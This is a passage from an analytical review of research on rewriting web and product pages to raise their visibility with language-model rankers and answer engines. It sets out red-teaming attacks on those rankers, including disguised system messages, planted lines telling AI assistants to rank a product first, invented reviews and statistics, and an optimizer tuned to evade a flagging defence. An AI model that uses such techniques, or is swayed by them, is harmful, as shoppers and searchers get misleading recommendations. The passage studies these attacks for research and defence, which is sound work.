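When only the visibility reward was dropped, the small model still reached 34.4% on research questions, so most of the gain came from imitating the larger model and following the rules. Dropping only the agreement reward lowered visibility slightly, from 38.5% to 37.8%, so at least in this test, keeping the original's meaning did not reduce a page's visibility.

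Preferences differed more between kinds of query than between models. When the developers labelled the rules with keywords, 79% to 84% of the keywords overlapped between any two of the three models. The keywords for research questions and the 2024 GEO query set overlapped by 88%, but those for shopping queries overlapped with these two sets by only 35% and 40%. Shopping rules put more emphasis on instructions and clear recommendations. Rewriting with rules learned from another model or kind of query still worked better than leaving the text unedited, but rules learned from the same model and kind of query worked best.

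### Choosing features before writing the page

*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents FeatGEO, which describes a page by 13 numbers instead of editing an existing text. These numbers include the page's length, the density of lists, the amount of statistics and quotations, and the strength of the authoritative tone. FeatGEO searches for combinations that score well on both visibility in the answer and quality as judged by a language model.

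FeatGEO starts by asking a model for queries on one topic and noting which web pages the answers cite most often. The feature values of those pages become the first candidates. GPT-4o-mini writes a page for each candidate, and FeatGEO places the page among five competitors and measures both scores. It discards any candidate that another beats on one score and at least equals on the other, then makes random changes to the remaining candidates and repeats the process. This produces a set of compromises, from the most visible page to the best-rated one. The main experiment used eight candidates over eight generations and took about 366 model calls and 29 minutes per query.

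| Model writing the answer | Unedited page | Best fixed style | FeatGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2% | 3.7% | 10.2% |

All nine fixed styles and AutoGEO's rules made the page less visible than leaving it unedited, probably because the pages in the table were advertisements that a language model had already written. When Liu and Xu applied the same methods to pages written by people, eight of the nine fixed styles helped, and AutoGEO raised visibility from 18.7% to 22.9%. They suggest that rewriting fills gaps in style or structure, and that fluent machine-written pages have few such gaps.

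The comparison favours FeatGEO because it can write a new page while the other methods edit an old one, and because its result in the table is for the most visible page from a search with repeated feedback. Part of its lead over fixed styles may therefore come from this freedom and the extra attempts, rather than from planning a page's features before writing the text.

Liu and Xu held one feature at a time to its minimum and found that statistics and cited sources contributed most to visibility. Unique information, meaning content that competing pages lack, slightly reduced visibility in some cases. If the gains came from telling readers something new, unique information should have increased visibility.

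### Attacking the rankers on purpose

Bagga and colleagues red-teamed the rankers, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, to test whether the rank gains from their rewrites came from better content. The defence is a clause in the ranking prompt that instructs the ranker to move clearly misleading, manipulative or unrealistic descriptions towards the bottom and name them in a separate list. The flag rate is the share of rewritten listings on that list.

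They wrote fourteen fixed attack prompts, had GPT-4.1 apply each one to 200 target listings, and ranked the results with five models. Each cell in the table shows the average number of places gained, followed by the flag rate in brackets.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the ranker | −3.9 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −3.3 (100%) | −0.3 (94%) | 0.4 (77%) |
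| Disguised system messages | −3.8 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −3.7 (100%) | 2.5 (77%) | 3.4 (21%) |
| Invented reviews | −3.8 (99%) | −3.0 (100%) | −2.7 (100%) | 0.5 (87%) | 1.6 (76%) |
| Invented awards | −3.7 (100%) | −2.1 (100%) | −1.9 (95%) | 0.7 (72%) | 0.9 (68%) |
| Invented statistics | −3.3 (98%) | −1.6 (100%) | −2.2 (97%) | 1.7 (63%) | 1.8 (60%) |
| Extreme superlatives | −4.1 (100%) | −4.2 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −2.8 (100%) | −2.3 (100%) |
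| Urgency and fear | −3.8 (100%) | −4.1 (100%) | −3.4 (100%) | −2.8 (99%) | −2.2 (99%) |
| Repeated keywords | −2.8 (91%) | −3.4 (100%) | −2.3 (100%) | −1.3 (85%) | −1.4 (88%) |
| Formatting tricks | −3.5 (99%) | −3.6 (100%) | −3.1 (100%) | −0.9 (94%) | −0.4 (86%) |
| Technical jargon | −4.1 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −3.3 (100%) | −1.8 (96%) | −0.6 (92%) |
| Personal success story | 0.0 (13%) | −3.0 (81%) | −1.1 (38%) | −1.3 (53%) | −1.0 (60%) |
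| Hints that rivals are inferior | 0.3 (25%) | −1.5 (89%) | −0.5 (75%) | 0.1 (53%) | 1.5 (34%) |
| Hints that rivals disappoint | −0.2 (35%) | −1.7 (87%) | −1.2 (87%) | 0.3 (55%) | 1.3 (52%) |
| Imitation of a balanced review | 0.4 (10%) | 0.5 (18%) | 0.7 (3%) | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (15%) |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini penalized most of the attacks heavily. Bagga and colleagues emphasize that, across all 70 results, attacks with higher rank gains tended to be flagged less often. They conclude that the clause leads rankers to penalize open manipulation.

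They then modified their prompt optimizer to look for attacks that raise a listing's rank without getting it flagged. They ran it for six rounds from each of four starting prompts: superlatives, urgency and fear, the imitation review, and, as a control, the ordinary authoritative style. The optimizer received feedback from the same four training rankers as before, so GPT-5 and Claude were again unseen test rankers.

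Across the 20 combinations of starting prompt and ranker, optimization lowered the flag rate by an average of 60 percentage points and improved the rank change by 2.2 places. The superlatives prompt began with a 100% flag rate on every ranker and ended below 8%. On GPT-5, its rank change went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52. The urgency prompt ended with gains on all five rankers, between 0.41 and 0.83 places. The exception was the imitation review, which already had a low flag rate and ranked worse on every ranker after optimization.

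The final versions of the three adversarial prompts call for neutral, precise descriptions without exaggeration, and they no longer call for manipulation. The optimizer arrived at these instructions, which are close to honest copywriting, even though it had an incentive to evade the defence. Bagga and colleagues therefore conclude that rank gains with this clause and these rankers come from better content rather than manipulation.

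### What the red-teaming leaves open

The results support that conclusion best for blatant attacks on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Seven of the fourteen fixed attacks raised the listing on DeepSeek despite the clause, and eight did on Llama. Disguised system messages gained 3.4 places on Llama, three times as much as the best one-sentence rewrite. The exact ratio is uncertain because the one prompt used in both tests, the authoritative style, lost 0.07 places on Llama over 2,000 pairs but 1.54 over these 200, a gap too large for sampling error. Still, the largest gains in the study came from manipulation.

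DeepSeek's results also show that flagging a listing and ranking it low are separate behaviours. It flagged 63% of the listings with invented statistics, yet as a group these listings rose by 1.7 places on average. The average doesn't show whether the flagged listings also rose, or whether they fell and the unflagged ones rose enough to outweigh them.

The link between low flag rates and high gains partly results from the test's design. One model produces both the ranking and the list of suspicious products, and its prompt includes an instruction to rank those products lower. A negative correlation would therefore appear even if the flags were wrong. If the model fails to detect a false claim, the product would avoid a flag and could also rank higher. Finding such cases requires checking the rewritten listings against facts from a source other than the ranker.

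The imitation review is the clearest example of the problem. Bagga and colleagues include it among their attacks because it copies a style that language models tend to treat as credible. The seller writes the text as if it were an expert's editorial review, mentions one small drawback and immediately offsets it, and suggests a good reputation without giving a source. It was the only attack to raise listings on all five rankers, and no ranker flagged more than 18% of the results. Its average gain of about 0.7 places exceeded that of each of the four prompts produced by the stealth search. A shopper who mistook the text for an independent review would be misled about who wrote it, even if every product fact were correct.

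The search for stealthy attacks was also less hostile than its name suggests, because its instructions, like those of the ordinary version, told the optimizer to maintain factual accuracy. The drift towards honest prose may partly reflect that request, as well as GPT-4.1's own tendencies. Six rounds from four starting points cover few of the possible attacks, and Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't exhaust the range. The search did not find the best available attack, since its final results were weaker than those of a fixed prompt it had started from.

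Even the neutral prompts it produced could leave buyers less informed. One asks the rewriter to keep all important facts but forbids negative statements, so a rewriter could reasonably delete "the outside gets hot" from the kettle description, leaving nothing in the text for the ranker to flag.

Some direct evidence about truthfulness comes from three volunteers, who compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and scored their faithfulness from 0 (complete fabrication) to 100. The mean was 91.1, and no rating fell below 77. The lowest-scoring rewrites contained ordinary sales embellishments, such as an added claim that a raincoat's zipper was easy to use. These ratings suggest that fabrication was uncommon, and they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

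But the panel assessed only the optimized authoritative prompt, which strictly forbids adding or inferring details. That prompt gained 0.12 places on average, with almost no effect on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The panel did not assess the GPT-5 and Claude rewrites that had gained the most, or the final prompts from the stealth search. Its results therefore show that an optimized rewriter can stay mostly faithful, but not that faithful rewriting produced the larger gains.

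### Did the answers improve?

AutoGEO's developers instead looked for improvement in the answer the user receives, which a cooperative rewrite should not make worse. The table shows their results for research questions, before and after the prompted version rewrote one of the five documents. All scores are percentages.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
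| Visibility of the page | 20.2 → 43.8 | 19.5 → 35.5 | 20.2 → 30.5 |
| Key points covered | 40.3 → 42.4 | 38.3 → 38.4 | 39.5 → 39.2 |
| Citation precision | 96.1 → 97.0 | 91.5 → 94.3 | 96.5 → 85.0 |
| Clarity | 60.1 → 62.0 | 66.4 → 67.5 | 60.6 → 62.8 |
| Insight | 51.1 → 53.8 | 54.6 → 56.1 | 46.2 → 49.2 |

With Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, all the table's measures of the answer stayed level or improved slightly. This supports the claim that the rewrites did no general harm, but it is weaker evidence that they added much. On Gemini, the rewritten page's visibility more than doubled, while the share of key points in the answer rose by only two percentage points. Gemini seems mostly to have drawn similar content more from the rewritten page and less from the other four.

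Claude's results do not fit the claim that utility was preserved. Citation precision, which measures how well the citations support the answer's statements, fell by 11.5 points on research questions and by 4.7 on the 2024 GEO query set. The small trained model caused almost the same drop on research questions. But clarity and insight rose, so a reader might have preferred an answer with less reliable references.

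The shopping results are harder to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini, clarity fell from 66 to 54 under the prompted version, while with Claude it rose from 58 to 67. The small model barely changed either score. The 54 and the 67 each resemble the normal score of a different model, so some entries in the published table may be in the wrong columns.

AutoGEO also did better than two attacks that insert instructions into a page. The attacks reached a visibility of about 31% on Gemini and lowered the answers' scores for clarity and insight by only one to three points. The paper says such attacks always degrade utility, but one of them slightly improved citation precision and the other slightly reduced contradictions with the reference answers. Small changes in these scores are therefore poor evidence of whether a method is cooperative or hostile. A language model also assigns the scores, so they may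 favor confident, tidy prose, as the ranking models do.

### A high quality score for an invented brand

Liu and Xu's results show that such scores can be badly wrong even when judges from three developers agree, which would normally count as good evidence. FeatGEO's pages scored slightly higher than the unedited ones with all three answering models, for example 81.5 against 79.2 with GPT-4o-mini. Two further judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also ranked FeatGEO first.

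The pages were advertisements. A model read the competing pages and suggested a realistic brand name to promote. The writing instructions then called for impressive statistics about the brand, a sense of urgency and authentic-sounding testimonials. For a query about the French Revolution, the page began as a history lesson and led into a pitch for HistoryQuest Academy. It included a warning that places were limited and a claim that 90% of participants felt more able to discuss history, although nothing in the process supplied data about participants.

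That page scored 87.8 out of 100 for quality. The best-rated page for the same query, which also promoted the academy and mentioned limited places, scored 92.7. The judge rewarded fluency, structure and apparent credibility without checking whether the offer existed. One of the score's seven components is the page's influence on the answer, so greater visibility can directly raise the score. When Liu and Xu kept unique information at its minimum, average quality rose by 0.14 points, which suggests that the judge wasn't rewarding new information either.

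Even by this lenient standard, quality and visibility could conflict. The page that scored 87.8 had a visibility of 23.7%, compared with 8.4% for the better-rated page. The more visible page had more quotations, smoother prose and a more assertive tone. Liu and Xu also say it had more statistics and citations, but their figures show fewer of both. On a food topic, the search found high visibility with little loss of quality, so the conflict depends on the subject.

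Adding information while leaving the style mostly alone is a cleaner test of whether better content improves visibility. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* describes a system that turns a page into simple statements about how things are related, then looks up neighbouring facts in a knowledge graph, a database of such relations. It picks relevant facts that the page lacks and adds each one as a short clause or sentence beside the related passage. Visibility rose by up to 15.9% on measures taken from the answer's text and by up to 17.6% on a language model's ratings. Citation gains were nearly twice as common as losses. This is some evidence that adding missing facts raises visibility, as polishing the style does, although the measures cover visibility and its stability, not the accuracy of the added clauses.

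### Human grades in live ranking contests

Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had people grade the edited documents in *Automatic Document Editing for Improved Ranking*. Like the passage-replacement program that Goren and colleagues built, the study aimed for higher rank, faithfulness and quality. They presented it at the SIGIR information-retrieval conference, and an earlier version circulated as *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025).

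Bardas and colleagues gave GPT-4o a document, the query and examples of past rankings, and asked for a version that would rank higher but stay very similar. The most effective prompts showed either pairs of documents with the higher-ranked one marked, or whole ranked lists. The study used two conventional rankers: LambdaMART, which combines hand-designed features, and E5, which compares numerical representations of the query and the text. Neither processes a list as a language-model ranker does, so the study is better evidence of how a rewriter behaves under an incentive than of what language-model rankers favor.

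To measure faithfulness, a separate model checked whether the previous version supported each sentence of the new one. The score was the share of supported sentences divided by the share the previous version achieved when checked against itself. On documents from past contests under LambdaMART, the two best prompts scored 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.73 for students who had edited their own documents and 0.79 for the passage-replacement program. GPT-4o's edits gained slightly more rank than the program's, but much more of their content was unsupported by the earlier text. Bardas and colleagues call the prompts' scores "still quite high", which seems generous for a prompt that asked for a very similar document.

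The rewriters did better in live contests against students, which covered 15 queries and three rounds under the E5 ranker. Promotion is the change in rank as a share of the largest change possible. Five annotators judged each document, and a majority decided whether it was relevant and whether it was valid, meaning neither keyword-stuffed nor useless.

| Author | Promotion | Faithfulness | Valid | Relevant |
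|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown pairs | 0.098 | 0.84 | 82% | 80% |
| Students in those contests | 0.029 | 0.82 | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, shown lists | 0.050 | 0.88 | 91% | 80% |
| Students in those contests | −0.013 | 0.87 | 73% | 66% |

Human judges who had no part in the ranking found GPT-4o's documents relevant more often than the students' in both sets of contests. But the prompt that improved rank the most produced fewer valid documents than the students did, while the prompt with the smaller gain produced more. Optimizing harder for rank may have reduced quality, but two prompts and 15 queries are too few to establish a trend.

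The grades compare GPT-4o's documents with those of its opponents, not with earlier versions of the same documents, so they can't show that an edit improved the text. They do show that a rewriter can pursue a higher rank and still produce text that most people consider relevant. The annotators were not asked to check facts, so a text they judged relevant could still contain a false claim.

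## Can a rewrite promote an item that serves the user worse?

A rewrite can promote an item that serves the user worse, and it usually did in SafeGEO, a test by Wen and colleagues that appeared in June 2026 and scored the products themselves. They chose products that fell short of what the shopper had asked for and gave those products misleading seller pages. Most of the products rose into the ranker's top three, while honest pages in the same format barely changed their positions. It is harder to say which part of the misleading pages caused the rise, because pages designed to keep the warning about the flaw were about as effective as pages that removed it.

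### Fixed products, changing pages

Wen and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests by hand, 100 for each of six product types: meeting-transcription software, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks, air purifiers, headphones and office chairs. A good recommendation for each type depends on checkable facts, such as battery life. ChatGPT's shopping tool searched the web for each request and found about 20 candidate products, along with pages about them. The researchers replaced the real product and company names with invented ones, so a ranker could not rely on brand information from its training.

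GPT-5.5 then supplied the labels for each product's hidden reference utility. For each request, the researchers randomly drew three targets from the products that were not right answers, 1,800 in all. Of these, 97.4% failed at least one hard requirement, and the rest met them all but had a lower utility than the best product. Only 46 of the 1,800 belonged in the top five.

For each test, GPT-5.5 rewrote one target product's seller page using the fixed ten-line template. The request, the rival products, the other pages and the target's real attributes stayed the same, so a rise in rank couldn't mean that the product had become more suitable.

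The attacks combine seven devices:

- Unsupported fit claim: the page claims that the product meets the requirement it fails.
- Caveat omission: the page leaves out the limitation.
- Relevance flooding: the page adds praise that has little to do with the request, such as awards.
- Authority laundering: the seller's page poses as an independent guide.
- Evidence padding: the page adds expert-sounding or benchmark-like language that doesn't support the claim.
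- Salience manipulation: headings, "quick answer" lines or questions and answers push the product forward.
- Model-directed instruction: a line tells AI assistants to rank the product first.

Of the 22 variants, seven use one device each, seven combine devices by type, and eight imitate pages that a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or a list of frequently asked questions. The main results come from these eight realistic variants.

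In one case, a start-up wants transcription software that includes single sign-on (a shared company login) on its cheapest paid plan. CanopyMeet Pilot, an invented product, doesn't meet this requirement, and its truthful page lists the feature outside that plan. The version of the page that uses all seven devices includes a "buyer checklist" that marks the requirement as satisfied.

The rankers were prompted to take must-have requirements and documented caveats seriously, to be wary of vague marketing language, and to ignore any instructions inside the source documents.

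### How far the flawed products rose

Wen and colleagues tested three open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, released in late 2025 and 2026, and a larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives percentages, and its attack columns average the eight realistic variants.

| Ranker | Target in top three: original page | Target in top three: truthful rewrite | Target in top three: attacks | First choice breaks a hard requirement: truthful rewrite | First choice breaks a hard requirement: attacks |
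|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 79.6 | 16.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8 | 8.1 | 78.3 | 24.2 | 83.7 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4 | 12.7 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.2 | 4.6 | 72.6 | 23.0 | 73.4 |

The truthful rewrite had almost no effect. It changed the share of targets in the top three by 0.2 points on Gemma and by at most 2.3 points on any ranker, with a slight drop on DeepSeek. A tidy layout therefore can't explain a rise of 68 to 78 points.

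The control text is plainly written, though. The published example describes CanopyMeet Pilot in ordinary product-page language, as a plausible option to compare with others. The control therefore shows that an honest, neutral page does not raise an unsuitable product's ranking, but not whether an equally honest page written as confidently as the attacks would. It also can't show whether an honest rewrite would help a suitable product with a poor description, because the suitable products were never targets.

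On Gemma and Qwen, the truthful pages seem to have helped the shopper a little. The share of recommendations that broke a hard requirement fell from 22.7% to 16.9% on Gemma and from 30.5% to 24.2% on Qwen, probably because each truthful page clearly stated the target's limitation, which made the target easier to rule out.

The size of the effect also depended on the position of the seller's page and the number of documents in the input. Wen and colleagues normally gave DeepSeek 22 documents. When the seller's page came first, 75.9% of targets reached the top three, compared with 58.4% when it came last. The figure rose to 99.3% when they cut the input to five documents, presumably because fewer pages were left to contradict the seller. Aggarwal and colleagues also gave their model five pages, so short inputs are a realistic concern.

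Bagga and colleagues concluded that rank gains reflected better content, but they had no hidden score for how well each product suited the shopper.

### Pages that kept the warning

The template makes it possible to check whether the attacks work only by lying or hiding the product's flaw, or whether ordinary stylistic rewriting also plays a part. Only two devices, the unsupported claim and the caveat omission, are allowed to change the line that states the product's limitation. Four of the eight realistic variants use neither, so their pages should still state the limitation.

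| Realistic variant | Line stating the limitation | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation-padded note | Kept | 80.7 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 78.7 |
| Popularity-heavy profile | Kept | 79.3 | 73.4 | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| Independent buyer guide | Kept | 80.7 | 77.6 | 92.6 | 77.9 |
| AI-directed source text | Kept | 76.3 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 51.3 |
| Caveat-buried FAQ | Removed or softened | 80.8 | 80.6 | 88.9 | 77.5 |
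| Selective comparison note | Removed or softened | 84.0 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 82.3 |
| False-fit checklist | Replaced by a false claim | 75.4 | 76.1 | 84.2 | 79.1 |
| All seven devices | Replaced by a false claim | 79.7 | 76.2 | 95.9 | 62.8 |

On Gemma, the four variants that keep the warning place an average of 79.3% of targets in the top three, and the four that change it place 80.0% there. The citation-padded note and the selective comparison note give the cleanest comparison, because both use the same two devices but only the second omits the warning. The omission raised the top-three percentage by only 3.3 points on Gemma and by no more than 3.6 on any other ranker. A seller could apparently keep the warning and still get nearly all of the benefit.

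This does not show that style alone caused the result, because all eight realistic variants use salience manipulation. In the published example of this, one line calls CanopyMeet Pilot "a leading shortlist match", and a question-and-answer line confirms it as a top choice for this request and "a direct fit for the user's needs". That verdict is false for a product that fails a requirement, even if the precise limitation appears a few lines away.

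The rankers' explanations point to these verdicts. In one case, the shopper needs a backpack with a compartment for a 16-inch laptop, and the target's sleeve is smaller or has no stated size. Gemma noted the problem and ranked the backpack 20th when given the truthful page, but ranked it first as "a direct fit for the user's needs" when given the citation-padded note. It cited lines 1 and 8 of the page, two of the lines that salience manipulation may rewrite. It cited the same two lines in four of the six cases that Wen and colleagues describe in detail.

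They published no complete citation-padded page, so the template's rules are the only evidence that the warning stayed in. If GPT-5.5 sometimes broke the rules and dropped it, the comparison would be less reliable. The labels also describe a page's contents only roughly. Two variants combine salience manipulation with a model-directed instruction, yet on Gemma one put 76.3% of targets in the top three and the other 20.6%. The first is meant to read like a real page and the second is a diagnostic combination, so the wording must matter a great deal.

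Wen and colleagues infer that a page's coherence and plausibility matter more than the number of devices in it. DeepSeek's results don't fit that explanation well, because they were almost identical for the same two variants (51.3% and 52.0%). They also barely differed between the realistic and diagnostic versions with all seven devices.

Adding an explicit instruction to the model often made the attack less effective. Salience manipulation alone put 62.5% of targets in Gemma's top three, but the diagnostic version that also included an instruction put only 20.6% there. On DeepSeek, the same addition cut the figure from 70.9% to 52.0%. The rankers may have treated the instruction as a sign that the page was unreliable. An outright false claim alone was also less effective on Gemma than salience manipulation, putting 44.8% of targets in the top three. A specific lie can contradict another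 page in the input, which is less likely with a vague claim that the item is a good fit.

The SafeGEO pages are closer to everyday rewriting than the word "attack" suggests. Their phrase "a direct fit for the user's needs" resembles "the ultimate choice for families", which is how an authoritative rewrite described a blender. But the SafeGEO pages repeat the claim in prominent places and tie it to a particular request, so the results don't show how far one such phrase would raise an ordinary description in the ranking.

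### Did misleading citations cause the rise?

Wen and colleagues explain the attacks in three steps: the ranker relies on misleading lines from the seller's page, overlooks the product's deficiency, and moves the product up. To test this, they gave Gemma matching cases with truthful and misleading pages and compared its answers.

Gemma missed the deficiency in 54.1% of cases when its evidence had shifted towards the misleading page, and in 6.7% when it had not. When Gemma missed the deficiency, the target reached the top three 92.8% of the time. Of the targets that entered the top three, 49.7% did so after both the shift in evidence and the missed deficiency.

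About half of the rises therefore had other causes. Even when Gemma identified the deficiency, the target still reached the top three 58.6% of the time. In one case, it flagged an office chair's page as seller-controlled but still ranked the chair first, although the chair was over the shopper's budget. DeepSeek often cited the evidence against the target but promoted the target anyway, so its main problem was weighing the evidence.

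Across the 22 variants, those that led the ranker to cite more misleading lines also put more targets in the top three (correlation 0.91 on Gemma and 0.99 on DeepSeek). Part of this correlation comes from the test's design. Rankers had to cite evidence for each of their top three products, including any target they placed there, and the target's own seller page was an obvious source.

It is also hard to tell whether the cited lines caused the ranking, because rankers had to give the full ranking before their reasons and citations. A ranker could have placed the product first for some other reason and then found lines to justify it. Stronger causal evidence is that the effect shrank, but did not disappear, when rankers had to check the evidence before ranking.

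### A bad first choice in a mostly sound list

The attacks seem much more damaging by one of the study's measures than by another. On Gemma, the share of first choices that broke a hard requirement was about 59 percentage points higher than with the truthful rewrite. The utility-weighted quality of the top five fell by only about 6 points, from 74.4% to 68.6%.

The first measure gives a single product a pass or a fail. The second compares the weighted utilities of five products with those of the ideal order. A bad product at the top can turn a pass into a fail on the first measure even when the four products below it are reasonable.

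Suppose the five best products for a request each have a utility of 0.8, and the ranker lists exactly those five. The weights for the five places are about 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95, so the total is 0.8 × 2.95, or 2.36. Now a target with a utility of 0.275, the average in this study, takes first place. The other products each move down one place and the last drops out:

> new score = (0.275 + 0.8 × 1.95) / 2.36 ≈ 0.78

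Quality falls from 100% to 78%, and the violation rate for this request rises from 0% to 100%. If that happened in 59% of cases, average quality would fall by about 13 points.

The real drop was about half as large, probably because Gemma's lists were already far from ideal. The product that a target pushed out of the top five was sometimes a poor match too. Even with truthful pages, Gemma put one of the hidden right answers first in only 4.7% of cases. The attacks therefore mostly took first place from products that met the hard requirements but weren't the best available. At least one right answer still appeared in the top three in 67.9% of cases, down from 71.2%.

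The quality score also gives partial credit for hard requirements. A backpack that meets two of three gets two-thirds of the credit, even if failing the third makes it useless to the shopper. The score uses only the utilities and leaves out the reference ordering's rule that a product failing any hard requirement ranks below every product that meets them all.

Which measure matters more depends on how many of the recommendations the user considers. A shopper who compares five products would still find good ones in most lists, but someone who buys the first recommendation, or lets an agent buy it, would get an unsuitable product about three times in four. The whole list got worse by more on DeepSeek, where quality fell by 11.9 points and right answers in the top three by 10.

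### Invented pages and disputed labels

The conditions favoured the attacker, because GPT-5.5 wrote each synthetic seller page for one request, with knowledge of which requirement the product failed. A real seller writes one page for many shoppers and rarely knows their exact words. Such a seller could still call a product "a direct fit", but would need to know a shopper's requirement to write a checklist that addresses it.

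Wen and colleagues also deliberately used unsuitable products as targets. The study shows how easily a misleading page can promote such a product, but not how often sellers publish such pages or what share of ordinary rewrites do harm. The test covered only text and one exchange with the shopper, and it did not include the leading commercial models as rankers.

The hidden labels are another reason for doubt. In the 60-case audit, two people labelled ten cases for each product type without seeing GPT-5.5's answers.

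| Label | Agreement between the two people | GPT-5.5 and each person |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper requires | 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Whether a product meets a requirement | 76.7% | 78.8%, 75.2% |
| Which of two products has higher utility | 78.1% | 81.7%, 77.8% |
| Which product is best | 91.7% | 90.0%, 87.0% |

GPT-5.5 agreed with each person about as well as people agreed with each other. But people disagreed about whether a product met a requirement in almost a quarter of cases, mostly because the pages didn't give enough information to decide. Some of the study's violations are similarly uncertain. One air purifier counts as flawed because its room coverage is missing or uncertain, but it might suit the shopper.

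Such errors can't explain why the targets rose, because the same labels applied to the truthful and misleading pages. But they make the amount of harm less certain. Some of the promoted products may have been acceptable, in which case the only harm to the shopper was a recommendation made without good evidence.

### What a cross-encoder adds

Most experiments on stylistic rewriting have no hidden scores for the items. Nimase and colleagues' cross-encoder results offer a weaker check. Quotations, statistics and citations raised targets in the rankings of all four language models but not in those of the cross-encoder, where quotations lowered them by almost one place in a list of ten. The composite rewrite raised targets with both kinds of ranker.

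The difference extends beyond these styles. Across 15 methods, the rank correlation between the cross-encoder and the language models was only 0.17 to 0.59, whereas the language models correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. The language models seem to rank text higher when it looks well supported, while the cross-encoder does not seem to. GPT-4o-mini had only the product description when it added the quotations and figures, so it probably invented many of them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect exploitation.

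The cross-encoder's scores can't show whether a rewritten item serves the user worse, because they seem to depend on how closely the text matches the query. An invented quotation lowers the score, but a real one could lower it too. The composite's gain is just as hard to interpret, because headings that repeat the product type could improve the match whether or not the sales copy is honest.

Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one cross-encoder and no human judges. A stronger test would fact-check each added claim, then rank versions of the same item that differ only in whether the added claims are true. If both versions rose equally, the appearance of evidence would be enough to raise an item.

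### Irrelevant text with a perfect score

Relevance models also make mistakes. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested whether such models would accept passages containing irrelevant text. It used queries from two standard search test sets to test five retrievers, four rerankers that score each passage separately, as the cross-encoder does, and two language models that rated each passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

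One attack inserted a random sentence into a highly relevant passage. Another placed the query in front of an unrelated passage or a string of scrambled words. The table shows results for MonoT5-large, one of the rerankers, and for GPT-4o. A passage in first place outranked about 100 others found by a conventional search.

| Manipulated passage | MonoT5-large: first place | MonoT5-large: top five | GPT-4o: perfect score |
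|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage, random sentence at the start | 0.0% | 42.1% | 53.2% |
| Relevant passage, random sentence at the end | 1.4% | 88.0% | 30.6% |
| Query three times, then an unrelated passage | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Query three times, then scrambled words | 39.0% | 72.8% | 0.0% |

MonoT5-large often ranked nonsense text first when three copies of the query preceded it. GPT-4o gave none of those passages a perfect score, but it gave perfect scores to more than half of the relevant passages even when they opened with a random sentence. When the relevant passage was about 200 words long and written by GPT-4o itself, every version with a random opening sentence got a perfect score.

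Some of these scores are defensible, since a passage that answers the query still does so after someone adds a stray sentence, and a search service might reasonably keep it near the top. It is harder to defend ranking the altered passage above the clean original, which another reranker, MonoT5-base, did 16.7% of the time when the sentence was at the end. GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 41.4% of passages containing a hateful sentence, which is also hard to justify.

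These results make the cross-encoder an unreliable way to judge rewrites. A higher cross-encoder score may mean only that the text repeats the query, and a high score from a language model may not reflect anything the author has added. Tamber and Lin did not test rankers that order a whole list at once, so their percentages don't carry over to the shopping experiments. SafeGEO's relevance flooding is the closest equivalent, because it adds praise that has little to do with the request. Used alone, it put 42.2% of targets in Gemma's top three and 28.8% in Qwen's.

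### When references made no difference

The strongest contrary evidence on added references comes from an older paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which tested them on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied real web pages on both sides. A model then read one paragraph for each answer and had to choose between the answers using only those two texts.

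The researchers measured how convincing a paragraph was by its win rate. For a paragraph *p* that supports "yes", this is

> win rate(*p*) = (number of comparisons in which the model answers "yes") / (all comparisons of *p* with paragraphs that support "no")

Each paragraph was compared with at least five others, in both orders to reduce position bias. The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured the change. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the text to measure the effect of a meaningless edit.

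Wan and colleagues found that adding references, supplying more information or sounding more confident had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing to the models. Adding an opening sentence that said which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. They conclude that the models relied too heavily on relevance.

Later results are mixed. Adding citations brought no significant gains on Puerto and colleagues' questions, but it raised products' rankings in Nimase and colleagues' tests of language models. SafeGEO's evidence padding, used alone, raised the share of target items ranked in the top three from 3.4% to 52.2% on Gemma and from 4.6% to 66.7% on DeepSeek.

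None of these directly repeats the 2024 experiment. Wan and colleagues used models that are now old, including LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4, and a yes-or-no answer is less likely to reveal a small preference than a ranked list is. SafeGEO's padding also contains more than a reference. In the published example, it includes a verdict, written as benchmark-style notes, that the product is a top candidate for the buyer's criteria.

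The most effective edit in the 2024 study was a sentence saying that the text was about the question. Salience manipulation, the strongest single technique on three of the four rankers in SafeGEO, similarly makes a page look like the answer to the shopper's request. But the 2024 sentence took no side, while the SafeGEO page states that the product is a good fit. Neither study tested both kinds of sentence on the same product page, so it is unclear how much of the flawed products' rise in rank depended on that false claim.

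## What happens when many sources rewrite at once?

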